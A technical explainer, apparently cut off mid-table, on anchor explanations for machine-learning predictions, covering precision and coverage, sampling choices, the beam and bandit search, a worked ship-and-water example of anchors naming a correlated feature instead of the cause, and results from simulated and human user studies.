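# Anchor explanations: precision, coverage, and the difference between causes and correlated features

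## What an anchor explanation claims, and how it can name the wrong feature

An anchor explanation is a short if-then rule that accounts for one prediction of a machine-learning model. The rule names a few features of the input and guarantees that, while those features stay the same, the model will almost always give the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin first sketched the method in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) and introduced it in its present form in *Anchors* (2018). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, describes anchors as a widely used baseline for methods that give each feature a score.

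The method treats the model as a black box, a function *f* that anyone can query but whose workings are hidden. It explains a single prediction *f*(*x*) for a single input *x*. In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues used a model that combines 400 decision trees, too many for anyone to take in at once, to predict whether a loan will go bad. The rule they extracted for one of its predictions is easy to understand: an applicant with a FICO score (an American credit rating) of 649 or less gets the prediction "bad loan".

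For this to work, the rule has to use features that a person can recognise, even if the model works on something different. These features are the columns in a table, the words in a text, and usually superpixels in an image. A superpixel is a patch of neighbouring, similar pixels that counts as one feature.

### Precision and coverage

The standard example is the film review "This movie is not bad", which a neural network classifies as positive. An explanation should identify which words are enough to secure that classification. LIME, an older method from the same researchers, fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour around this one input and gives "not" a positive weight. A reader who assumed that "not" also counts as positive in "not good" would be wrong. The anchor is the pair "not" and "bad", so it clearly applies only to texts that contain both words.

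To check a candidate rule *A*, the method generates many altered versions *z* of the review that keep both words and vary the rest. It then counts how often the network still answers "positive". That share is the rule's precision:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\right]$$

The term in the brackets is 1 if the model gives *z* the same prediction as *x*, and 0 otherwise. *D*(*z*|*A*) is the distribution of altered inputs on which the rule holds, and E averages the term over that distribution. So precision is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the rule's features are fixed and the others change. If the model classified 970 out of 1,000 altered reviews as positive, the estimate would be 0.97. A rule counts as an anchor for *x* if it is true of *x* and its precision reaches a threshold τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95, which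 is also the default in Seldon's software module for images, *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_image module*.

High precision is easy to get by cheating. A rule that lists every feature of *x* applies to nothing except *x*, so it can never fail, and as Ribeiro and colleagues remarked in 2016, it is also useless. This is why the method needs a second measure, coverage:

$$\mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\left[A(z)\right]$$

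Here *A*(*z*) is 1 if the rule applies to *z* and 0 if it doesn't, and the average runs over all of *D*, not only the part where the rule holds. Coverage is therefore the share of inputs to which the anchor applies. In *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) give the example of a restaurant review whose anchor is the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". Its precision is 0.97 and its coverage is 0.12, so roughly one input in eight contains all four words, and the model almost always classifies those inputs as positive.

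"Share of inputs" is slightly ambiguous. In the 2018 formula, the inputs are samples from *D*, which for text means variations on one review, while Lopardo and colleagues describe coverage as a proportion of the documents in a corpus. A rule can therefore apply to many variations of a review but few documents in the corpus. Under either definition, the method looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach τ. It searches by adding conditions step by step and estimating precision from samples.

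### Where the other features get their values

The features that an anchor does not fix are its free features. Every altered input *z* needs a value for each free feature, and the sampling distribution, written *D* in the formulas, supplies these values. Precision depends on the rule, the model and *D* together, so changing *D* can greatly change a rule's precision even when the model stays the same.

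Two ways of drawing the free features matter most. Data-distribution sampling draws them as they occur in real data, given the values of the fixed features. If the rule fixes a ship in the picture, the background will be one that ships usually have. Independent replacement draws the free features without regard to the fixed ones, so the ship may end up in front of a kitchen. The same choice comes up for other explanation methods. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) describe it for SHAP, a method that scores each feature by averaging over the others. The average can use either the conditional distribution of the remaining features, which they label observational, or the marginal distribution, labeled interventional.

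The original anchor experiments look more like independent replacement than conditional sampling, even though *D*(*z*|*A*) is the usual notation for a conditional distribution. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the features in the rule and sample "the rest of the row as a whole". The 2016 paper is a little more explicit and describes taking whole rows from the dataset, except for the features that the rule constrains. This keeps the free features consistent with one another, but not necessarily with the fixed ones. Suppose the rule fixes "married" and the randomly chosen row belongs to an unmarried student of 19. The altered input is then a married student of 19, with the rest of the row unchanged.

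For images, the 2018 method superimposes another picture on the free superpixels, which its inventors call "quite unrealistic". Seldon's software fills each free superpixel with its average colour unless the user supplies background pictures. For text, the 2018 method replaces free words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar meanings, so the sentences stay coherent. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the default software instead replaces each free word with a meaningless placeholder with probability 1/2, independently.

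### Two kinds of cause, and a correlate

An anchor is a claim that a set of features is sufficient for a prediction, meaning that fixing those features is enough to keep the prediction the same. Some sufficient sets keep it with certainty, while anchors keep it with high probability. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes an anchor this way: "If these features are present, the prediction persists with probability P." This does not imply that the features cause the prediction, though it is easy to read it that way. To see why that reading is wrong, it helps to distinguish three things.

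A feature is a *cause of the prediction* if changing it, while keeping the other inputs the same, changes the model's output. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), which treats an image classifier as a causal model, includes the same condition when it defines a counterfactual as a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, "all else being equal". One can test whether a feature is a cause in a black-box model by editing the input and running the model again.

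The best-known case of such editing is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier that works from statistics of small image regions. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset carried a copyright tag near the bottom edge. The classifier no longer recognised a horse when the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, and it answered "horse" when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, so the tag was a cause of the prediction.

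It was not a cause of the real-world label. A *cause of the real-world label* is whatever makes the correct answer correct, which in a horse picture is the horse. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) makes the same distinction for a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to tell blond people from everyone else. Hair colour is causal for the label, while gender is a shortcut. Blond men are rare in the collection, so a classifier can classify many portraits correctly by relying on gender.

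A *correlate* is a feature that tends to occur together with a cause of the prediction but that the model does not use. Whether a feature is a correlate therefore depends on the model. Gender is a correlate for a classifier that uses only hair colour, but a cause of the prediction for one that has learned to use gender as a shortcut. People who work on shortcuts often use "correlated" to describe a feature's relation to the label instead. In that sense the copyright tag is merely correlated with horses, even though it was decisive for the classifier's prediction.

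A feature can also have two of these roles, causing the label but only correlating with a particular model's prediction. This combination is the one to worry about, because an explanation that names such a feature looks the same as it would if the model had learned to use that feature.

### An illustration: the ship and the water

Suppose an invented collection has 1,000 images, of which 500 show a ship. Of these, 480 also show water, and the other 20 show ships in dry dock or on land. No other image shows water. The correct label is "boat" whenever there is a ship. The model, however, outputs "boat" exactly when the image contains water, and uses no other feature. It labels 980 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its 98% accuracy does not reveal the problem.

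Now somebody asks for an anchor at τ = 0.95 for an image that contains both a ship and water, and for which the model outputs "boat". The features are "ship" and "water", each present or absent.

Data-distribution sampling measures the rule "ship" by keeping the ship and letting the water vary as it does in the data. Of the 1,000 images, 500 contain ships, so the rule's coverage is 0.50. The model outputs "boat" for 480 of those 500, so the rule's precision is 480/500 = 0.96. The rule "water" applies to 480 images, and the model outputs "boat" for all of them, so its precision is 1.00 and its coverage is 0.48.

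Both rules clear the threshold. The method prefers the larger coverage, 0.50 beats 0.48, and the anchor it returns is "ship".

The model predicts "boat" because of the water, and the ship is only correlated with that prediction. Removing the ship from the image while keeping the water leaves the output unchanged, whereas removing the water while keeping the ship changes it. But the image is labeled "boat" because it contains a ship, so a user worried about the model would be reassured to read "if there is a ship, the model predicts boat".

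Independent replacement instead keeps the ship and draws the water independently of it, at its overall rate of 480 in 1,000 images. The model outputs "boat" whenever there is water, so the precision of "ship" is 0.48, far below τ, and the method rejects the rule. A rule with no conditions would also score 0.48, because the model doesn't use the ship, so fixing it can't affect the prediction. The table lists all the possible rules, with coverage always counted over the 1,000 images.

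| Rule | Coverage | Precision, data-distribution sampling | Precision, independent replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| ship | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| water | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ship and water | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With independent replacement, two rules remain, and they have equal coverage. Choosing the shorter one gives "water", which is the right answer.

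These values are exact, so sampling error did not cause the first result. Under data-distribution sampling, the precision of "ship" is the share of ship images that contain water. The rule passes if that share is at least 0.95, so up to 25 of the 500 ships could be on dry land. Water never appears without a ship here, but a few ships appear without water, so the correlate, "ship", is slightly more common than the cause, "water", and therefore has higher coverage.

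A stricter threshold would help in this case. At τ = 0.97, the rule "ship" fails and "water" replaces it. But this works only because those 20 ships are out of the water. If all 500 ships were afloat, the rules "ship" and "water" would both have precision 1.00 and coverage 0.50, and no threshold could distinguish them. The more closely two features are correlated, the less precision and coverage can distinguish them, and we should expect close correlations in a collection of ship photographs.

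A model like this is plausible. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that, for almost all the boat pictures, the decision of the Fisher vector classifier with the horse tags depended mainly on water in the lower part of the image. Given a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane". They used heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its contribution to the output, and did not compute anchors, so their result doesn't show how often an anchor search would name the ship instead of the water. The direct check is to alter the water itself. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) describes a check that replaces the water with grass in boat pictures from the large ImageNet collection. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger of realistic filling with a generative model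 that paints the water back in around a ship.

We can't yet conclude that independent replacement is right and the other approach wrong. Someone who only wants to predict the model's output for the next ordinary photograph of a ship can do well with the rule "ship", which will be correct 96 times in 100. People disagree about whether the rule is also a good explanation, and five views are worth considering.

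Ribeiro and colleagues take understanding a model to mean being able to predict its behaviour on new inputs, so for them an accurate rule with a clear scope is enough. Others hold that the free features should vary independently of the fixed ones, because otherwise a cause's effect can be attributed to a feature that is only correlated with it. By contrast, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) argue in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* that free features should come from the data distribution, because crude replacements test a classifier on images unlike any it was trained for. A stricter view, rooted in logic, drops probability and accepts a rule only if the prediction holds for every possible value of the free features. Another view is that even a set of features that meets the strictest standard of sufficiency is not necessarily a cause, and that an explanation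 has to show what happens to the output when the named features change.

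## How the search trades coverage for precision

Which features an anchor names depends partly on how the method looks for them, so before weighing these views we need to go through the search. Ribeiro and colleagues state it as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{A\,:\,P(\mathrm{prec}(A)\,\ge\,\tau)\;\ge\;1-\delta}\ \mathrm{cov}(A)$$

This is the goal already described, the greatest coverage among the rules that reach τ, with one new symbol, δ. The method estimates precision from samples, and the estimate can be wrong, so the rule must reach τ with probability at least 1 − δ. When τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, both requirements are 95% and easy to confuse. With τ at 0.95, the prediction may change in up to 5% of the altered inputs. With δ at 0.05, we accept a 5% risk of certifying a rule whose precision is below τ because the samples overstated it.

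A small δ protects only against misjudging a rule's precision because of an unlucky sample. In the ship example, the rule "ship" has a true precision of 0.96 under data-distribution sampling, so drawing a million more samples would still give an estimate of about 0.96.

### Each condition costs coverage

An anchor joins its conditions with "and". Every text that contains both "not" and "bad" also contains "bad", so the longer rule applies to some of the texts that the shorter one applies to, or at best to all of them. If *A* ∧ *a* is the rule *A* with an extra condition *a*, then

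$$\mathrm{cov}(A\wedge a)\le \mathrm{cov}(A)$$

What one hopes to get in return is precision, but nothing guarantees it. Suppose that *D*(*z*|*A*) is a true conditional distribution, and let *w* be the share of *A*'s inputs that also satisfy *a*. Then

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=w\,\mathrm{prec}(A\wedge a)+(1-w)\,\mathrm{prec}(A\wedge\neg a)$$

where ¬*a* means that *a* does not hold. The old precision is an average of two others. Adding *a* raises it if the inputs that satisfy *a* keep the prediction more often than the ones that don't, and lowers it in the opposite case. A positive review might contain the word "slow", which pulls the model towards "negative". Fixing "slow" keeps it in every altered review, and the prediction then changes more often than before.

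In the loan model, a FICO score of 649 or less is enough by itself to anchor a prediction of "bad loan". For one applicant with a score between 649 and 699, the anchor for "good loan" also requires a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. The score alone isn't precise enough in that range, so the second condition adds the missing precision but excludes every larger and smaller loan.

The most specific rule matches only *x*. The algorithm can always fall back on it, so the search must eventually stop. This fallback can fail in software for tabular data, which usually sorts numbers into bins, such as ages 28 to 37. A rule made of bins also matches other people in the same bins, whom the model may classify differently. According to Seldon's documentation, some inputs therefore have no rule that reaches τ. The software then returns the failed rule with the highest coverage, so the precision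 reported with an anchor is worth checking.

The empty rule, at the other end, has no conditions and a coverage of 1. Its precision is the share of all samples that get the same prediction as *x*, so it is a valid anchor whenever that share reaches τ. Suppose a fraud detector predicts "no fraud" for 99 transactions in 100. For each of those 99, the empty rule has a precision of 0.99, and no other rule has higher coverage. The explanation is correct but names no features. For the one transaction in 100 that the detector flags, the empty rule has a precision of only 0.01, so the search must add conditions to raise it to τ. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that predictions of very rare classes may need very specific anchors.

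A rule with very few conditions can still be revealing. One model in the 2018 paper answers questions about a photograph of a dog. For "What animal is featured in this picture?" the anchor is the single word "What", and the model also answers "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

Most anchors lie between the two ends, and their length depends a good deal on how close *x* is to the point where the model changes its answer. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from American census data, in which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For a married blue-collar worker with a high-school education, the model puts the probability at 0.57, barely on the "yes" side. Almost any change to his features changes the prediction, so the anchor has to fix most of them. Its nine conditions cover country, capital loss, race, family relationship, marital status, age,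 sex, education and occupation, leaving out only type of employer, capital gain and hours worked. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that such an anchor conveys little except that the case is close, and that LIME's weights may be more useful here.

### Adding conditions in rounds

Testing every rule is impractical because a review of 20 words has more than a million possible anchors (2²⁰). The simplest version of the algorithm is greedy. It starts from the empty rule and repeatedly adds whichever condition true of *x* gives the highest estimated precision, stopping when the rule passes the test for τ. This tends to produce short rules, which tend to have high coverage, but the greedy version does not use coverage directly. It also cannot remove a condition that turns out to be a bad choice.

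Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which carries several rules forward at once. The number of rules is the beam width *B*, which they set to 10. Each round goes as follows:

1. Extend every rule in the beam by every condition of *x* that it does not yet contain.
2. Discard each candidate whose coverage is no greater than that of the best anchor found so far.
3. Keep the *B* candidates with the highest precision, as far as sampling can tell.
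4. Test each of these against τ. If one passes and covers more than the best anchor so far, it becomes the new best anchor.

The search ends when step 2 leaves no candidates. That step can safely discard a rule that covers too little because, by the inequality above, adding conditions cannot increase its coverage. Precision can rise or fall with each added condition, so rules cannot be safely discarded for low precision in the same way.

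On the invented ship images, the first round has two candidates, "ship" and "water", and both pass under data-distribution sampling. "Ship" has the larger coverage, 0.50, so it becomes the best anchor so far. The second round's only candidate, "ship and water", has a lower coverage of 0.48, so the search discards it and returns "ship". The greedy version would most likely have returned "water", because it selects by precision, and "water" has a precision of 1.00 against 0.96 for "ship". In this example, the change that makes the search better at its stated task also leads it to return the correlated feature.

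### Deciding where to sample

Step 3 takes the most computation. A second round on a 20-word review can have close to 200 candidates, and every sample requires another query to the model. Sampling every candidate equally would waste most of the samples on plainly bad rules.

Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice among candidate rules as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best-paying machine in a row of slot machines. Each candidate rule is a machine. To play it once, the algorithm draws an altered input *z* on which the rule holds, queries the model, and records 1 if the prediction is the same as for *x* and 0 if not. The average payout is the rule's precision. The goal is to identify the most precise rule with few queries, regardless of the payouts along the way.

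The bandit method they chose is KL-LUCB, by Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013). It keeps an interval around each rule's estimated precision. In the version that looks for a single best rule, it repeatedly picks out two candidates: the one with the highest estimate, and whichever of the others has the highest upper bound, meaning the rival that could still turn out to be better. It draws one more sample for each and updates their intervals. It stops once the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. If *A*\* is the candidate with the highest true precision, the chosen rule *A* satisfies

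$$P\big(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge \mathrm{prec}(A^*)-\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The beam search uses a variant that returns the best *B* rules with the same kind of guarantee.

Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, and leave it to later work to test how much these values affect the results. The tolerance ε is generous enough that a rule with a precision of 0.87 can replace one with 0.96 in the beam without breaking the guarantee. This does not make the final anchor invalid, because step 4 tests it separately. If τ lies inside a rule's interval, the algorithm keeps sampling that rule until the whole interval is above or below τ. But the tolerance can cause the search to drop a good rule early and end up with a longer one. The guarantee applies to each choice of candidates, not to the search as a whole, so the anchor it returns may not have the greatest coverage possible.

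### What it costs to certify a rule

How many samples does step 4 need? Suppose a rule's true precision is *p*, slightly above τ, and the observed share happens to equal *p*. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its true value, gives

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(p-\tau)^2}$$

For *p* = 0.96, τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05 that is 2.996/0.0002, or about 15,000 samples for a single rule. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the outcomes are as variable as the tosses of a fair coin. Outcomes that are 1 in 96 cases out of 100 vary much less. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in KL-LUCB, takes this into account. It measures how easily one can tell a coin with bias *p* from a coin with bias τ:

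$$\mathrm{kl}(p,\tau)=p\ln\frac{p}{\tau}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\tau}$$

The number of samples is then ln(1/δ)/kl(*p*, τ). For the same rule, the divergence is 0.00113, which gives about 2,700 samples. The table shows the same calculation for other precisions.

| True precision | Samples by Hoeffding's bound | Samples by the simple KL bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | about 15,000 | about 2,700 |
| 0.97 | about 3,700 | about 610 |
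| 0.99 | about 940 | about 120 |
| 1.00 | about 600 | 59 |

These sample counts are for testing one rule once. KL-LUCB compares many rules and checks its intervals repeatedly, and each check adds a chance of error. To keep the overall risk at δ, it needs wider intervals than the simple bound gives, and therefore more samples. For example, dividing δ equally among 100 candidate rules raises the 2,700 samples to about 6,700, without accounting for the repeated checks.

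The number of samples needed to decide whether a rule is an anchor depends almost entirely on how far its precision is from τ. In the ship example, "water" needs about 59 samples and "ship" about 2,700, although both are valid anchors under data-distribution sampling. The search might never reach a decision on a rule with a precision of exactly 0.95. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with two candidates that are hard to tell apart, and suggest a larger ε or δ or a cap on the number of samples. A cap could produce the better explanation here if the search abandoned "ship" and chose "water" instead, but only by accident.

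### For text, fewer words instead of more coverage

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) explain in *A Sea of Words* that the default software for text looks for the shortest rule that reaches τ, rather than the one with the greatest coverage, because coverage can take a lot of computation. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) call the two goals equivalent under the method's sampling.

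It is easy to see why. Because the software decides by a coin flip whether to replace each free word, a randomly altered review still contains all the words of an anchor *A* with probability

$$\mathrm{cov}(A)=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{|A|}$$

where |*A*| is the number of words in the anchor. One word gives 0.5, two give 0.25, and four give about 0.06. Which words they are makes no difference, so the rule with the greatest coverage is simply the shortest.

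This holds only if coverage is a share of altered reviews. As a share of real documents, the four-word restaurant anchor has a coverage of 0.12, not 0.06, and coverage depends heavily on which words the anchor contains. A rare word like "scrumptious" may well occur in fewer reviews than the pair "good" and "food". This is presumably why *A Sea of Words* says only that shorter anchors tend to cover more.

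Lopardo and colleagues then asked which words the shortest rule contains when we know how the model works. They analysed an idealised search that examines every possible rule, for classifiers that use word counts weighted by each word's rarity. They found that this search never includes a word the model ignores, because dropping the word would shorten the rule without changing its precision.

In the real software, the default search can name a feature that the model doesn't use, even when it replaces the free words independently. Lopardo and colleagues built a classifier that gives the word "indie" a weight of zero and ran the default search 100 times on one review. "Indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors, though not often. They suspect the approximate search is the cause, since the exhaustive one cannot produce this error.

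The opposite error, leaving out a word the prediction depends on, also occurs, and better searching wouldn't prevent it. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive exactly when it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly includes both words. If "very" is repeated *m* times and only "good" is fixed, the prediction changes only when the sampling replaces every "very", which happens with probability (1/2)^*m*. The precision of "good" alone is therefore 0.9375 with four copies, just under the threshold τ, and 0.969 with five, which is high enough for "good" to be the whole anchor. Lopardo and colleagues found the same switch in 100 runs of the default software, with some variation between runs. The threshold and the coin-flip sampling remove "very" from the anchor even though deleting all five copies would still change the prediction.

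When a model can reach the same answer in two ways, an anchor similarly shows only one of them. For example, a model might answer "positive" when a review contains either "good" or both "not" and "bad". If a review contains all three words, the anchor is "good", whereas LIME gives weight to all three. The anchor correctly identifies "good" as sufficient but doesn't show that "not" and "bad" together are also sufficient.

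For linear classifiers, which add up a weight for every word, the exhaustive search picks words in order of their weight times their rarity until the rule reaches τ. The default software follows this order only loosely. Lopardo and colleagues compared its anchors with the same number of the model's top words, using Jaccard similarity (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists). For a logistic regression, the average was 0.69 on short restaurant reviews, 0.35 on Yelp reviews and 0.32 on IMDB film reviews. When they kept only reviews to which the model gave a probability below 0.75, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59.

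The gap arises because a confident prediction stays the same when many words are removed. Many rules of the same length then pass the threshold, and the software returns one of them more or less at random, so a short anchor with excellent scores may be just one of dozens that pass. Anchors for close cases are longer and cover less, as in the census example, but they more closely match the words the model relies on.

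### Choosing several anchors together

One anchor that applies to a few per cent of inputs isn't enough to understand a whole model, so Ribeiro and colleagues also choose a set of anchors to show together, using a procedure called submodular pick. It computes an anchor for each of many inputs and starts with the one that covers the most. Then it repeatedly adds the anchor that covers the most inputs not yet covered. "Submodular" means that returns diminish, so an anchor adds less coverage to a large set than to a smaller set within it. For problems of this kind, this greedy method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage for a set of the same size.

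For a model of 400 decision trees that predicts which former prisoners will be arrested again, a single anchor covered 4.8% of the test cases on average. Ten anchors chosen by submodular pick covered about 50%. Ten average anchors with no overlap would cover only 48%, so the procedure must have found rules that cover more cases than average and differ from one another. This wider coverage doesn't reduce precision, because every rule in the set has already passed the same precision test.

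Two anchors in a set can apply to the same input and give different predictions, but this can't happen often. Every input in the overlap is an exception to at least one of the two rules, and at most 5% of the inputs each rule covers are exceptions. If both rules cover 0.10 of the same distribution, they overlap on at most 0.01 of it. Ribeiro and colleagues would alert the user when this happens and suggest raising τ.

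### Faster searches and wider rules

The number of queries becomes a serious obstacle when the model is large. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) needed an average of 513 seconds to compute one anchor for a film comment classified by the language model Llama 3 (8 billion parameters). To save time, their method reuses earlier rules. Whenever it computes an anchor from scratch, it also stores an intermediate version of the rule, which is short and has high coverage and a precision of about 0.8. For a new input, it finds the most similar earlier input and replaces each feature in the stored rule with its nearest equivalent, so "best" in one review might become "nice" in another. It then adds conditions in the usual way until the rule's precision reaches τ.

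With Llama this took 59 seconds, 8.74 times faster, and used 87% fewer samples. For the smaller models the speedup was between 1.69 and 2.11. The trade-off became somewhat worse, with average coverage for Llama falling from 0.10 to 0.09 and the average anchor growing from 4.34 words to 5.39. With another language model, Gemma-2-2B, coverage on film reviews fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to stored rules that don't fit the new input well, so the search has to add conditions to compensate. Irrelevant features from the stored rules could plausibly end up in an anchor this way, although a light round of sampling removes those that contribute little. Yu and colleagues also set δ to 0.6. By their definition, a rule then needs only a 40% probability of reaching τ, against 95% in the 2018 paper, so the two papers' running times are not comparable.

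Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, instead drop the black-box assumption. Their method works only for models made of many decision trees. It reads candidate rules directly off the trees, one for each path from the root to a leaf, and keeps those that are true of *x*. It then selects among them using answer-set programming, in which the user writes down constraints and preferences and a solver finds the combinations that best satisfy them. It sets no minimum precision. The table compares the results with those of anchors at τ = 0.95 for random forests and for LightGBM, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

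| Model and data | Tree rules: conditions | Precision | Coverage | Anchors: conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, income | 4.94 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 93.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| LightGBM, Taiwanese credit | 3.99 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 141.96 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| LightGBM, voting | 2.06 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 14.78 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Random forest, income | 6.37 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 3.07 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
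| Random forest, heart disease | 2.22 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 2.89 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

The precision of 0.87 in the first row would fail the test for an anchor, so much of that row's large gain in coverage comes from accepting lower precision. The next two rows are better evidence. On five of the 13 datasets where both methods ran with LightGBM, the tree rules had an average precision above 0.95 and covered several times as many cases as the anchors. With random forests, the tree rules were less precise on all 13 datasets and had higher coverage on eight. On the income data, they had both lower precision and lower coverage.

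I would be careful with the LightGBM anchors. They average 94 conditions, compared with three for a random forest on the same data, so I wonder how the inputs were encoded. Takemura and Inoue suggest that the precision requirement forced the search to choose very specific rules.

They also measured precision on real cases from the validation data, where a correlated feature can pass as easily as "ship" did. But their way of generating candidates offers some protection. Every condition comes from a split in one of the trees, so a feature that no tree uses can't appear in the explanation, although a feature that a tree uses may still make no difference to the prediction being explained.

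## The view that an accurate rule with a clear scope is enough

Ribeiro and colleagues base their case on the fact that people who work with a model often want to know, above all, what it will do next. To understand a model, in their sense, people must be able to predict its output and to tell which inputs they can't predict. An explanation that leaves people confident but often wrong has misled them, so Ribeiro and colleagues measure human precision, the share of a person's confident predictions that are correct. In 2016, they also aimed for people to be able to make such predictions often and with little effort.

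Anchors suit these aims well. A reader can check whether a rule's conditions hold, and knows that the rule gives no guidance if they don't. In one example from 2016, the anchor is the word "many". A model that answers questions about a photograph gives the answer "2" to about 95% of the altered questions that contain this word, including "How many zebras are in the picture?" A user who knows this rule can predict when the model will give a silly answer.

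A rule doesn't have to name causes to be useful for prediction. A falling barometer is a good predictor of a storm, though it doesn't cause the storm. Similarly, a bank employee can use the FICO rule to predict the model's next "bad loan" output correctly, whether the model uses the score itself or another column that rises and falls with it.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) puts this standard into a formula. If *e*(*X*) is the explanation for an input *X*, and *A*(*X′*, *e*(*X*)) means that this explanation also applies to a second input *X′*, then

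$$m^s=\Pr_{X,X'\sim\mu}\big(f(X')=f(X)\,\big|\,A(X',e(X))\big)$$

For two inputs drawn from the same distribution μ, the formula gives the probability that the model makes the same prediction for both, given that the first one's explanation covers the second. For anchors, this "global sufficiency" is their average precision over μ. If μ is the distribution of real data, the formula measures exactly what the bank employee wants to know, and no part of it depends on which features the model uses.

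The standard is also common outside the work on anchors, where it is called simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) traces one formal definition to DARPA, the American military's research agency, whose explainable AI programme asked whether a user can predict a model's behaviour from its explanation.

### Simulated users and real rows

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested anchors on simulated users, using the census data on income, the records of former prisoners and loans from Lending Club. They divided each dataset into three parts, trained the models on the first, computed an explanation for every row of the second, and applied each explanation to every row of the third. The models were a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network.

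Simulating a user of anchors is easy, because the user predicts the same output wherever the conditions hold and makes no prediction elsewhere. LIME's weights don't specify where they apply, so Ribeiro and colleagues simulated two kinds of LIME user. The naive user applied the weights to every row. The tuned user predicted only when the weights gave a probability above a threshold, which the researchers chose using the test results so that this user's precision would match that of the anchors. All values in the table are percentages.

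| Data and model | Anchor precision | Naive LIME precision | Anchor coverage | Tuned LIME coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
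| Re-arrest, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The precision figures are good evidence for tables because the test rows were real. During the search, the free features came from mixed rows, such as the married student of 19, so a rule could have passed on those rows and failed on real people. On average this hardly happened. Seven of the nine averages are above the 95% threshold, and the other two are just below it.

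Anchors do much less well on coverage. For the neural network trained on the prison records, an average anchor lets the user predict about one case in 90. The LIME user with a tuned threshold covered more rows than the anchors in five of the nine comparisons. But real users could not tune their thresholds this way, because the right value ranged from 67% to 91% and finding it would require the test results.

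The earlier simulation in the 2016 paper gave more hopeful coverage figures. Two well-chosen anchors covered 65% of the census data and 81% of a set of hospital records. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that both datasets suit anchors, because the models behave simply over most of the inputs.

In all these tests, the explained rows and the test rows came from the same dataset, so features that occurred together in one also occurred together in the other. The rule "ship" from the invented image collection would therefore pass such a test with a precision of about 0.96.

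### Twenty-six students

The human test used 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. For each of the two tables, income and re-arrest, a student saw ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then tried to predict its output for ten random test cases. The student did the same with ten more cases after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing a second. Anyone who saw anchors for one table saw LIME for the other. The students also predicted a model's answers to 20 questions about each of two photographs, before and after seeing an explanation.

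Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to answer only when they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Perceived coverage is the share of cases the students answered, and precision here is the share of those answers that were correct. The table shows the results after one explanation, with the precision before any explanation for comparison.

| Task | Precision before (%) | Precision, LIME (%) | Precision, anchor (%) | Perceived coverage, LIME (%) | Perceived coverage, anchor (%) | Seconds per answer, LIME | Seconds per answer, anchor |
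|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 43.1 | 28.5 | 13.0 |
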